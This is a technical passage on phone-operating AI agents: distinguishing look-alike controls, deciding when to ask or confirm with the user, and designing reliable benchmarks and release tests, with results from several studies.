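Even when an app offers functions, they may cover only part of what a user needs. An agent might find a hotel through a function and then have to book it on the screen. In OpenMobile-2, some apps have a few search functions, while others have more than ten for reading and changing information. In MAS-Bench, the number of shortcuts ranges from two for Google Calendar to 21 for Fitbit.

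That switch can also cause errors. After a function call, a real app may still display an old page, so an agent that relies on the screenshot could miss that the booking was made and repeat it by tapping through the app. An agent could also treat a booking as complete when the function's reply only confirms that the app received the request. The agent can check by calling a lookup function or loading a fresh page, such as the list of bookings.

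## Choosing the right control when several look alike

When an app has no function for the agent to call, the agent has to find a control on the screen, and more than one may fit the description. The agent can then choose the wrong one even if it is fast and the screen doesn't change.

### Kinds of ambiguity

| What makes the choice hard | Phone example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| One icon has different functions | A heart saves a song in one app and puts a product in the basket in another | The app's purpose and the rest of the screen |
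| The same button appears many times | Every dish on a menu has its own "Add" button | The text in the same row |
| A control is active or greyed out | "Continue" stays grey until the user ticks a box | The control's state and the step still missing |
| A control has no label | Two arrows, one for sending a message and one for forwarding it | The icon's shape and position |
| The instruction fits several targets | The user has two contacts called Alex | Earlier messages or an answer from the user |

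The UI tree can help an agent tell some of these controls apart. It normally records whether a control is enabled, so an agent that reads it doesn't have to judge by the shade of grey. It may also show which "Add" button belongs to which dish. However, some apps draw a button in grey but leave it enabled, so that tapping it brings up an error message.

With two contacts called Alex, the agent may read the screen perfectly and still not know whom the user means.

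### Right action, wrong target

Agents are much better at choosing the type of action a step needs than the element to apply it to. *SEE* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) measured these two skills separately on 419 recorded tasks from popular phone apps. Software built the tasks by exploring the apps, recording which action led to which screen, and joining these links into sequences averaging 12.9 steps. The whole dataset has about 25 interactive elements per screen, compared with 14 to 17 in six other datasets.

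| Model | Right kind of action (%) | Right element (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8 | 42.8 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 69.9 | 49.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on similar tasks | 97.9 | 69.9 |

The first column is an easy test. The success rates for each kind of action imply that about two-thirds of the steps are taps, so a model that always answered "tap" would score about 66%, almost as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Qwen3-VL-4B can clearly choose the right kind of action. It got 85% of "back" actions and 81% of swipes right, but only 55% of taps, which require choosing one element among many.

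The true gap may be somewhat smaller than the one in the table, because some answers marked wrong may have been right. Nobody annotated the tasks by hand, and even after automatic checks, a separate model judged 9% to 11% of a sample of the links between screens to be wrong.

Icons are harder to locate than text, even for a model that finds most targets. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters by giving it a higher reward the closer it aimed to the centre of the target. The model found 93.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-V2, compared with 87.4% for a version rewarded only for hits. On phone screens, it missed 1.7% of text targets and 8.1% of icons. Across phones, desktops and websites, 63 of its 82 errors involved icons.

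Tang and colleagues found two patterns in these errors. The model struggled with crowded screens such as maps, and it confused elements with a similar look or arrangement when the instruction didn't give enough detail to tell them apart. They conclude that the main difficulty is understanding what a symbol does, not aiming accurately.

A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning first did worse, finding only 88.7% of the targets and using 130 tokens per answer instead of 16. At the speed Dong and Jiang measured on a phone, the extra tokens would add more than six seconds between looking at the screen and tapping. The test only required the model to locate an element that the instruction had already described, so reasoning may still be needed to decide which dish meets a user's conditions.

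How a control is described also affects whether a model finds it. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with instructions that described an element's appearance and position, such as a black magnifying glass in a white circle, and with instructions that gave only its function, such as searching for recent posts. On Android screens, UI-TARS-72B-DPO found 93.0% of the elements from their appearance and position, but 80.0% from their function. UGround-V1-7B dropped further, from 93.5% to 71.0%. If an agent uses separate models for planning and grounding, the planner should therefore pass on both kinds of description, for example "the plus icon to the right of Margherita, which adds it to the basket".

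Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding limits agents much more than planning does. Across five platforms, GPT-4o alone completed 9.4% of single-app tasks, compared with 26.6% when UI-TARS-1.5-7B did the grounding. UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone completed 23.0%, so adding GPT-4o as a stronger planner gained only 3.6 points. But GPT-4o scored only 2.9% on grounding by itself, so it was bound to gain a lot from the help.

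Planning mattered more on the Android tasks, where adding GPT-4o raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate from 31.6% to 42.2%. A separate grounding model would probably help newer general-purpose models less.

### A model that could tell the dishes apart

An agent can also choose wrongly even when its model can recognise the right answer. *AndroidDaily* describes a pizza order in which the model rejected a dish as the wrong one when asked a plain question about it, but tapped that same dish when acting as an agent.

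The model could already tell that the dish was wrong, so more accurate grounding wouldn't have prevented this mistake. The agent may not have made the comparison at all because it also had to keep track of the task's history, the remaining goals and the available actions, but a single case can't establish that.

A simple safeguard might be to ask the model a separate yes-or-no question before an important tap. The question could be "The user wants a Margherita without olives. Does this row match?" This extra step adds delay, so it makes more sense before adding an item to an order than before opening a menu.

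### How UIAnchor separates the candidates

UIAnchor, the agent that Zhou and colleagues built after their study of failures, separates finding the controls from working out what they do. It has four stages:

1. Find the candidates. An image model outlines anything on the screenshot with a visible boundary, and text recognition finds the words. The software discards tiny outlines and near-duplicates.
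2. Infer what each one does. If there is informative text within 60 pixels of an icon, such as "Share", UIAnchor takes the icon's function from that. Otherwise, a small vision model examines the icon together with the area around it.
3. Check before the tap. UIAnchor calculates how well the chosen candidate fits the plan and whether the screen is ready.
4. Check after the tap. A model compares the screens before and after, and decides whether the action finished the current part of the task, made progress, led to the wrong place or changed nothing.

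In the last two cases, UIAnchor chooses a specific repair. It can go back, reopen the app, make a new plan, or choose a different control.

The first stage of UIAnchor works well on phones. In tests on ScreenSpot-V2, it found 99.0% of text elements and 91.5% of icons on phone screens. OmniParser-v2, which uses a model trained to detect icons, found 93.5% of text elements and 85.3% of icons. But if misses are independent, UIAnchor has only a 41% chance of finding all the icons in a task that needs ten.

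The 60-pixel rule works less well on lists. The text nearest to a plus icon on a menu might be the price, which doesn't identify the dish, or the name of the dish in the next row. A fixed number of pixels also covers less of a higher-resolution screen. For repeated buttons, a developer would do better to group everything in the same row before matching.

The check after the tap can miss a look-alike mistake because the wrong button often produces the expected kind of change. The number on the basket goes up by one whichever pizza the agent adds, so the agent has to read the name of the dish in the basket to catch the mistake.

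### What the confidence score lets through

Before a tap, UIAnchor calculates

C = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × F

where S measures how closely the candidate's text matches the planner's description of the target, and F measures whether the context is suitable. F takes into account whether the target is visible, whether a dialog covers it and whether the right app is in front. It ranges from 0 to 1.

If C is at least 0.7, the agent taps. If C is 0.3 or lower, it makes a new plan. If C is between 0.3 and 0.7, it taps but records the action in case it needs checking later.

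Suppose a menu has two "Add" buttons, one for a Margherita and one for a Marinara. Nothing blocks the screen, so F is 1 for both. The user wants the Margherita. Its button has a text match of 0.82, and the Marinara's has 0.80.

- Margherita: 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.892
- Marinara: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.880

Both scores are well above the 0.7 threshold, so UIAnchor would accept either button. The threshold doesn't test whether one candidate is clearly better than the other.

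A developer can detect a near-tie by also requiring a minimum margin between the two best candidates, such as 0.05. Here the margin is 0.012, so the agent would stop and look more closely. If it then compared the full text of each row, the matches might become 0.95 and 0.60. The scores would then be 0.97 and 0.76, and the agent could safely tap the first button. If the two scores stayed close, it would have to ask the user.

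Another weakness of the formula is that it is quite permissive. When F is 1, the context alone contributes 0.4, so even a candidate with a text match of zero scores above 0.3 and the agent taps it. When F is 0, a text match above 0.5 is still enough for a tap. A developer should therefore set a separate minimum for each part.

### What UIAnchor achieves

Zhou and colleagues combined AndroidWorld with 51 tasks of their own and sorted them into five levels of difficulty. "Small" controls measure less than 100 by 100 pixels. From level 2 up, the screens also contain distractors.

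| Level | Tasks | Qwen3-VL-4B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Mobile-Agent-v3 (%) | UIAnchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: under 10 steps, large controls | 24 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| 2: the same, with distractors | 49 | 59.2 | 46.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| 3: 10–20 steps, small controls | 54 | 31.5 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 52.8 |
| 4: 20–30 steps, small controls, several apps | 27 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 35.2 | 51.9 |
| 5: 30 or more steps, small controls, several apps | 13 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

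UIAnchor leads most clearly at level 4, where it beats Mobile-Agent-v3 by 16.7 points, or four to five tasks. UIAnchor is based on Qwen3-VL-4B, which on its own almost always fails at that level.

Distractors did surprisingly little harm when the controls were large. Of the four agents and models in the table, only Qwen3-VL-4B did worse at level 2 than at level 1. Success fell sharply at level 3, but those tasks have smaller controls and more steps, so we can't tell from the table which matters more. The levels also depend partly on the results, because when a run failed, the researchers judged control size by the control at which it failed.

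UIAnchor's planner and executor alone completed 59.5% of AndroidWorld tasks. Adding the stages that find and label controls raised this to 62.9%, and adding the controller that runs the checks raised it to 67.2%. These were gains of about four and five tasks, respectively. A final round of training that rewarded successful runs made a larger difference, raising success from 51.8% to 67.2% with both additions in place.

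The controller had a larger effect in nine apps that weren't in the training data. Removing it cut the success rate on 37 tasks from 61.1% to 50.4% and halved the rate on editing tasks. These figures cover the whole controller, so they don't show how much the confidence score contributes.

Part of the controller would also be hard to offer to ordinary users. It detects brief messages, such as "Added to basket", through LSPosed, a tool that intercepts Android's internal calls. LSPosed requires a rooted phone, meaning one whose owner has unlocked full control of the system.

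UIAnchor took 2.7 seconds per step when its model ran on a server and 4.7 seconds on a smaller computer nearby. On a Xiaomi 17 Ultra, the model took 72 seconds, apparently also for one step, since reading 1,400 tokens at the phone's measured speed takes 67 seconds.

The separate search for candidates mainly helps small models. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's grounding accuracy on phone screens from 62.9% to 85.4%, but the 8-billion-parameter version reached 86.8% without it. A model like Qwen-UI-Agent, which already grounds well, has little room to improve on similar screens.

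### Training on ambiguous controls

Models get little practice with look-alike controls because automatically collected training data contains few of them. *HATS* (Shao, Gao et al., 2026) reports that when software explores apps at random, over 70% of the runs it records consist of obvious actions such as opening a menu. Cases where two identical plus icons do different things are rare, and the instructions written for them often omit the detail that tells the icons apart.

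HATS looks for such cases and repairs the instructions:

1. It explores an app and records a series of actions.
2. A model writes an instruction that describes them.
3. The system follows this instruction from the same starting screen.
4. It calculates R, the share of the original actions that the second run reproduced.

If the instruction is "tap the plus icon" and the screen has two plus icons, the second run may tap the other one, which lowers R. HATS then adds the missing context to the instruction and tries again. It keeps the example only if R is at least 0.7 and the instruction works reliably.

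A low R also tells HATS where to explore next. It gives each example a hardness score of

1 / (R + 0.01)

An example with an R of 0.2 scores about 4.8, and one with an R of 0.9 scores about 1.1. HATS therefore returns more often to the parts of an app where instructions are easily misunderstood.

Shao and colleagues compared HATS with OS-Genesis, which explores at random and writes each instruction once. Both produced about 1,000 training examples. InternVL2-4B completed 22.6% of AndroidWorld tasks after training with HATS and 11.3% with OS-Genesis. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 24.4% and 11.5%. On a subset of AndroidWorld tasks, three rounds of repair raised success from 16.0% to 23.1%, so clearer instructions probably account for part of the gain.

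These are old, small models, and their success rates are far too low for everyday use. The results also cover whole tasks, so they don't measure how often the trained models chose correctly between two similar controls.

Fan and colleagues directly tested whether models choose the right control, and training on their crowded screens raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by nine points. But the improvement didn't carry over well to AndroidControl, another set of recorded phone tasks, where accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.2% with detailed instructions and rose from 73.5% to 75.1% with general ones. Developers should include screens from the intended apps in the training data rather than rely on crowded screens in general.

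### Narrowing the list and asking the user

*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes RecAgent, which treats a crowded screen and an unclear request as separate problems. On a crowded screen, RecAgent searches for elements relevant to the current subgoal by keyword, by similar meaning and by asking a language model. It combines the results into a short list of perhaps ten elements and chooses one. If the tap fails, it returns to the previous screen, removes that element from the list and chooses again.

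When a request is unclear, RecAgent asks the user to clarify. If someone says only "order me a coffee" and the agent reaches a screen with several levels of sweetness, it asks which one they would like. It then updates its next subgoal with the answer.

With GPT-4o, RecAgent completed 47.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 40.5% for M3A, a difference of about eight tasks. AndroidWorld's instructions normally give the agent everything it needs, so the gain probably comes from the shorter list and the retries, and it isn't evidence that asking questions helps. A shorter list wouldn't help the agent tell the two "Add" buttons apart, since both match the keyword.

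Questions take up the user's time, which the agent is supposed to save. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person spends about 20 seconds actively using the phone for a task of 8 to 12 steps. If each question takes 10 seconds to read and answer, two questions cancel the saving. RecAgent also has a model decide after every successful action whether to ask a question, which lengthens the step even when it doesn't ask one.

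Asking is worthwhile when

p × c > q

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, c is the time a wrong tap would cost the user, and q is the time the question takes.

If an agent has a 30% chance of opening the wrong film page, and going back takes ten seconds, the expected loss is three seconds, so it should try without asking. If it has a 10% chance of messaging the wrong Alex, and sorting out the misunderstanding would take ten minutes, the expected loss is one minute, so it should spend ten seconds asking the user first. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer can't trust a model's own estimate of its chance of error without comparing it with how often the model is wrong.

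A good question names the choices. "Alex Chen or Alex Moore?" is quicker to answer than "Which contact do you mean?", and it shows the user what the agent has found. The agent should keep the answer in its notes so that it doesn't ask again in the next app. If the instruction itself is ambiguous, the agent should ask at the start, while the user is still looking at the phone.

### When to undo and when to confirm first

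An agent that taps the wrong control can go back and choose again if the tap only opened a page, but if the tap changed something, the agent also has to undo the change. For example, if it adds the wrong pizza to the basket and presses "back", that pizza stays in the basket, and choosing again adds a second one. The agent has to remove the wrong pizza and check the basket before it continues.

An agent can also undo its own work by tapping a toggle twice. A second tap on a heart icon, for example, usually removes the item from the user's favourites. An agent that wrongly thinks its first tap failed may tap again and reverse a correct action. It should check the heart's current state before doing anything else.

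Some apps show an "Undo" button for only a few seconds, which may not give a phone agent enough time to tap it. A more permanent way to reverse the action, such as restoring an email from the archive, is safer. The agent should know how to do this before it makes the first tap.

An agent has to get confirmation before any action it can't fully reverse, including payments, permanent deletions, public posts and messages. Many apps let the sender delete a message, but the recipient may already have read it. Google's Gemini follows this principle by stopping just before checkout.

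The risk also depends on what the neighbouring controls do. Archiving an email is harmless, but if the "Archive" icon is next to a similar "Delete" icon, the agent should treat the tap as a possible deletion. It could open a menu where both options have text labels or, if there is no such menu, ask the user.

A confirmation request helps only if it includes the detail that might be wrong. If the agent has picked the wrong Alex, the user can notice the mistake in "Send 19:40 and 21:15 to Alex Moore?" but not in "Send this message?" If the agent asked before every minor tap, people would learn to approve requests without reading them.

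After the user agrees, the agent could still press the wrong button. For a payment, it is safer to leave the final tap to the user.

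## Testing whether an agent is ready for use

After adding these safeguards, a developer needs to test the whole agent. Paired tests can separate the causes of failure because the two versions of each task differ in only one respect.

### Four paired tests

| Problem | Easier version | Harder version | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow responses | The screen freezes while the model works | The screen keeps running | The task and the events on the screen |
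| Moves between apps | Copy an address from one note to another | Copy it from a note to a calendar event | The number of steps and of values to carry |
| Unfamiliar apps | Set an alarm in a clock app used in development | Set it in a different clock app | The goal, starting state and test of success |
| Look-alike controls | One "Add" button on the screen | Several "Add" buttons | The target's size and position |

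The frozen and running versions correspond to Chen and Wang's Paused and Live conditions. The developer has to script the change, such as an advert that loads two seconds after the screenshot.

Before the second test, a person should do both versions and count the steps, because agents fail more often on longer tasks, even within one app.

A useful way to test how an agent handles look-alike controls is to change the page around a target but not the target itself, as *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) does. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) keeps the screenshot the same and changes the instruction, from the icon to the right of a button to the one on its left. A model that always picks the most prominent icon gets one of the two right, so a pair counts as correct only if both answers are. On the pizza menu, the agent would have to add the Margherita in one run and the Marinara in another to pass.

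A developer can find good distractors among the elements that agents have wrongly clicked before. *ConClick* (2026) examined ten models and found that most wrong clicks hit another element, and that different models repeatedly chose the same wrong elements.

### What to hold constant and what to record

Both versions need the same model, phone, app version, account contents, step limit and time limit. The instructions should also have the same wording, unless the test is about wording. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), for instance, gives each model both detailed instructions and short goals. It's best to alternate the two versions, because if all the frozen runs come first, heavy load at the model provider later in the day could look like an effect of the running screen.

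Besides the log of each step, the developer should record how long each run took, why it ended and any change the task didn't call for. Runs stopped by a CAPTCHA or an expired login need their own category but should still count toward the total number of runs.

Testers should then compare the results task by task. Suppose an agent completes 12 more of 100 tasks with the screen frozen than with it running. If 15 tasks succeed only when frozen and three only when running, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the numbers are 32 and 20, the difference is still 12 tasks, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses paired tests of this kind on repeated desktop runs.

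### AnyAppBench: the same goal in different apps

Tran and colleagues built AnyAppBench to run the third of these tests on a large scale. It has 100 tasks in ten categories, such as calendars, maps and text messages. Each task runs in the apps AndroidWorld uses for its category and in several others, which gives 520 combinations of task and app. The benchmark uses 11 apps from AndroidWorld and 41 new ones.

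The instruction, the starting state and the condition for success stay the same. For each combination, the researchers wrote a check that reads the result from that app, so "an alarm is on for 6 p.m." means the same thing in every app. They also confirmed that a person could finish the task using only the agent's six basic actions.

The 11 agents without a separate grounding model completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. The table covers some of the 13 agents tested and separates AndroidWorld's tasks from those written for AnyAppBench.

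| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps (%) | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps (%) | New tasks, original apps (%) | New tasks, new apps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 15.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro does about as well on new tasks as on AndroidWorld's own when it works in AndroidWorld's apps, but it does worse in new apps. UI Voyager-4B's success rate falls by more than half when only the tasks change, which suggests that its training fitted it closely to AndroidWorld's tasks.

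The new apps may be harder than the original ones, so the drop doesn't prove that agents have merely learned the original apps. A person confirmed that each task is possible, but it may take more steps in some apps than in others. Success also varied widely among the new apps, typically with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points. A developer therefore needs results for each app the agent will support, rather than an average over other apps.

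Tran and colleagues also gave five agents a list of subgoals that named no particular app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories and fell by 3.5 in the other five. Evidently, knowing the subgoals wasn't enough for the agents to find the controls in an unfamiliar app.

### VenusBench-Mobile: tasks that depend on a changing screen

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on what users might ask for rather than on what each app can do. Its 149 main tasks use 27 open-source apps and fall into nine categories, including vague requests, follow-up instructions and interruptions. The best system completed 36.9% of them, using Gemini 3 Pro to plan and UI-Venus-72B to choose where to tap.

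In the dynamic-state category, the agent has to react to information that appears while it works. One task is to record audio and pause the recording between 14 and 16 seconds. An agent that takes five seconds to tap would have to decide to pause at about ten seconds. In another task, eight text messages arrive one after another, and the agent must save only those that contain certain words.

The ten systems in Gong and colleagues' conference results had an average success rate of 2.0% in this category. Each scored either 0% or 10%, which implies that there were ten tasks and that the systems succeeded in two of 100 attempts. An earlier table also includes MAI-UI-8B, which added one more success.

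The Gemini system did much better when it was only interrupted, completing 75% of the tasks with an incoming call, an app crash, a failed action or an unrelated pop-up. An agent can often clear an interruption and carry on, but it can't go back to the fifteenth second of a recording. Still, the 2.0% doesn't measure slowness alone, because the text-message task also needs memory and there is no frozen version to compare with.

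Another part of the benchmark tests 20 tasks in five versions: the original, a rewording, a Chinese translation, a dark theme and a tablet layout. The Gemini system completed 25% to 35% of the tasks in each version, but only three tasks (15%) in all five. Some of that inconsistency may be unrelated to the changes, since an agent can also fail when it repeats an identical task. Running the original version five times would have shown how much the results vary without any changes.

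Most of these systems date from early 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better. A model graded 90 of the 149 tasks, so the scores include its grading mistakes.

### Simulated or commercial apps

A simulated app can start every run in the same state, freeze on command and show an advert at a chosen moment. Software can check the stored result exactly, and a wrong order costs no real money. Testers can also easily vary a simulated app. *OpenApps* (2025) changed the content and appearance of its simulated apps in eight ways and found that agents' success on 15 simple tasks could differ considerably between versions.

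A simulated app may not behave like the real one. In the Meituan app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves quick pay on. *Trace2World* describes a simulated version that turned it off at the first tap. An agent that never confirmed would pass a check of the final setting in the simulation but fail on a real phone.

*Trace2World* tested simulated apps against 200 recorded tasks from real ones. With the best earlier method, the simulation reached the right end point in 94.8% of the tasks but matched the real app's screens, data and behaviour throughout in only 59.8%. With *Trace2World*'s own method, it matched them throughout in 91.1%. A developer should therefore compare a simulation with recordings of the real app, step by step, before trusting its results.

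Commercial apps are the ones people use, but they are hard to test agents on because they change without notice, show different content to different accounts and don't expose the data needed to confirm that a task succeeded. *AndroidDaily* keeps app versions and accounts fixed where possible, but still treats its success rates as valid only for the time of testing. Comparisons between agents tested in the same period are more reliable than the rates themselves.

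*MobiFlow* records people doing a task in a real app and merges the recordings into a map of screens that an agent can move through. Seven recordings were enough to cover the ways of posting a comment on Weibo, a Chinese social network. When an agent does something the map doesn't include, the screen stays the same, goes blank or shows a prompt. The map makes runs repeatable, but it can't show what a wrong tap would have done in the real app or whether the agent would have recovered.

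It makes sense to run the paired tests and any dangerous ones in simulated apps first. The final test should use physical phones with the apps the agent will support.

### How precise AndroidDaily's scores are

Gemini 3 Flash completed 62.0% of *AndroidDaily*'s 350 tasks. The 95% margin of error for a success rate p on n tasks is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 5.1 percentage points here. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the agent's success rate on all of them would probably lie between 57% and 67%.

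The margin of error is wider for any part of the benchmark than for the whole. Gemini 3 Flash completed 44 of the 74 tasks that involve several apps, or 59.5%, with a margin of 11.2 points. Halving that margin would take about 300 such tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro completed 12 fewer of the 350 tasks than Flash, a difference of 3.4 points. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so Pro could easily be the better model. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task might show which is better.

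These margins don't account for mistakes by the judge or for the possibility that users will give the agent different tasks from those in the test.

### What one run per task can't show

*AndroidDaily* ran each task once, because a run on a physical phone can take up to 40 minutes. A score of 62% could therefore come from an agent that always completes the same 62% of the tasks and always fails the rest, or from one that has a 62% chance of completing each task.

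The first agent is dependable once the user knows what it can do, but the second would complete a weekly shopping order three times in a row only 24% of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running every task several times and calculating

C = average of (2pₜ − 1)²

where pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. With enough runs, the first agent would score 1 and the second about 0.06.

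Real agents fall in between. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), between 11.8% and 20.4% of desktop tasks, depending on the model, scored zero in at least one of three runs and above zero in another. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents on professional desktop software, Kimi-K2.6 completed 28.7% of a set of tasks in one attempt. With six attempts, it completed 45.6% at least once, but the share it completed every time fell as the number of attempts grew.

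*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many studies rely on one run or don't say how many they used. A developer with limited time can run a wide range of tasks once to estimate average performance, then repeat a smaller set five or ten times to see how consistent the agent is. The repeated set should include the tasks users are likely to delegate every week.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

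*AndroidDaily*'s judge, GRADE, is a vision-language model that collects evidence from a run's screenshots, then compares it with written rules for the task. The rules cover what the agent must do, how good any written answer must be, and what the agent must avoid, such as making a payment the user only wanted to preview.

Human reviewers labelled 879 runs, and GRADE agreed with them on 87.37%.

| Reviewers' label | Passed by GRADE | Rejected by GRADE | Total |
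|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 188 | 25 | 213 |
| Failure | 86 | 580 | 666 |

That agreement partly reflects how many of these runs failed. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the reviewers 75.8% of the time. GRADE passed 12.9% of the failed runs and rejected 11.7% of the successful ones. Almost a third of the 274 runs it passed had failed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a success rate. If the true rate is 20% and GRADE's error rates carry over, the expected measured rate is

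0.20 × 0.883 + 0.80 × 0.129 = 0.28

so the agent appears to succeed 28% of the time. At a true rate of about 52% the two kinds of error cancel out, and above that the judge makes agents look worse than they are. Running the calculation backwards turns Gemini 3 Flash's 62% into about 65%.

This correction still works when the new agent has a different success rate from the agents the reviewers checked, but only if the judge's two error rates stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains that these rates may change because different agents produce different runs, and some runs are harder to judge. The paper cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

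*AndroidDaily* may contain an example. If GRADE's error rate applied to an agent that failed every task, that agent would be expected to score 12.9%. MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7%. GRADE probably passed a smaller share of that agent's failures than of other agents', although chance could also explain the gap.

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of each agent's runs. Suppose the judge passes 98 of 350 runs, or 28%, and people check 70 chosen at random. They find seven failures that the judge passed and two successes that it rejected. The judge passed a net five runs too many, or 7.1% of the sample, and subtracting this from 28% gives a corrected success rate of 20.9%. With only 70 checks, the correction is uncertain by about eight percentage points, so a developer who needs a precise figure has to check more runs.

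People who check the runs also need training. On 100 visually ambiguous runs, five non-experts using the written rules matched the expert label 56% to 67% of the time, while GRADE matched it 73% of the time. GRADE's results also depend heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-4o, it passed 279 of the 666 failures. The standard version uses Gemini 3 Pro, which is also one of the agents it judges, and the model may miss the same detail in both roles.

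### Release criteria by kind of task

An average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that completes all of 90 searches and half of ten payments averages 95%, but it is too unreliable to be trusted with payments. The average also gives an abandoned search the same weight as a private message sent to the wrong person. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit that good results elsewhere can't offset.

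The thresholds below are suggestions. A developer would adjust them to the app and to the harm a mistake could do.

| Kind of task | Minimum success | Time within which 90% of runs finish | Wrong irreversible actions | When the agent must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find information | 90% | 2 minutes | None in 300 runs | The information isn't there |
| Change a setting or an alarm | 95% | 2 minutes | None in 300 runs | The request doesn't match the screen |
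| Send a message or post | 95% | 3 minutes | None in 3,000 runs | Before sending, with the recipient and text shown |
| Book or buy | 95% up to checkout | 5 minutes | Software blocks the final payment | Before payment, with the item and price shown |

To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at a kind of task at least 95% of the time, a developer needs 59 runs with no failures, or 93 runs with only one failure. The runs have to cover different tasks of that kind, because setting 59 alarms in one clock app is no evidence of how the agent would perform in another.

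The test also needs a time limit for each run, since an average isn't enough here either. If nine runs take one minute each and the tenth takes 20, the average is under three minutes, but one user in ten will have given up before the agent finishes.

Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. If an agent takes no wrong irreversible action in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 runs, that limit is 1%, or one wrong message in every hundred tasks. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without one. At six minutes each, those runs would take 300 hours on one phone, so they are practical only on many simulated phones at once. For payments, blocking the last tap in software is much easier than proving that the agent will never get it wrong.

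Checking only the end of a run would miss some of these mistakes. An agent could send the times to the wrong Alex, notice, and then send them to the right one. *CORA* (2026) therefore labels the safety of individual steps in its phone benchmark, Phone-Harm. A developer should also count wrong actions that the agent proposed and the user refused, since another user might have approved them.

Testing whether an agent stops when it should requires tasks that it can't or shouldn't complete. Using recorded phone screens, *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) paired each ordinary instruction with an impossible one, such as tapping the red button when all the buttons are blue. GPT-5 chose the right action for 76.2% of the ordinary instructions, but it stopped for only 4.4% of the impossible instructions that contradicted themselves and 1.1% of those that contradicted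 the screen.

Prompting GPT-5 to check first whether the instruction made sense raised these last two figures to 50.6% and 48.4%, without reducing its success on ordinary instructions. This change is easy to make, but the agent still went wrong about half the time. Huang and colleagues got better results by also adjusting the model's internal activity when it showed signs of a conflict. Qwen3-VL-32B then stopped in 84.2% and 71.4% of cases, and its success on ordinary instructions fell by only one point. Developers who rent a model over the internet can't normally use this method because it requires access to the model's internals.

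These tests cover single screens, while VenusBench-Mobile covers full tasks. For example, an agent might be told to delete "all three notes" from a folder that contains four, and should ask the user what to do. The Gemini system, the best overall, handled one of the 22 tasks of this kind correctly.

Developers have to mix the impossible tasks with ordinary ones, because an agent that always stopped would pass every impossible one. They should report both how often the agent carries on when it should stop and how often it stops for no good reason.

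A passing result applies only to the versions of the agent and apps that were tested. After an update to either, the developer should at least repeat the tests for the affected apps, starting with the actions that users can't undo.
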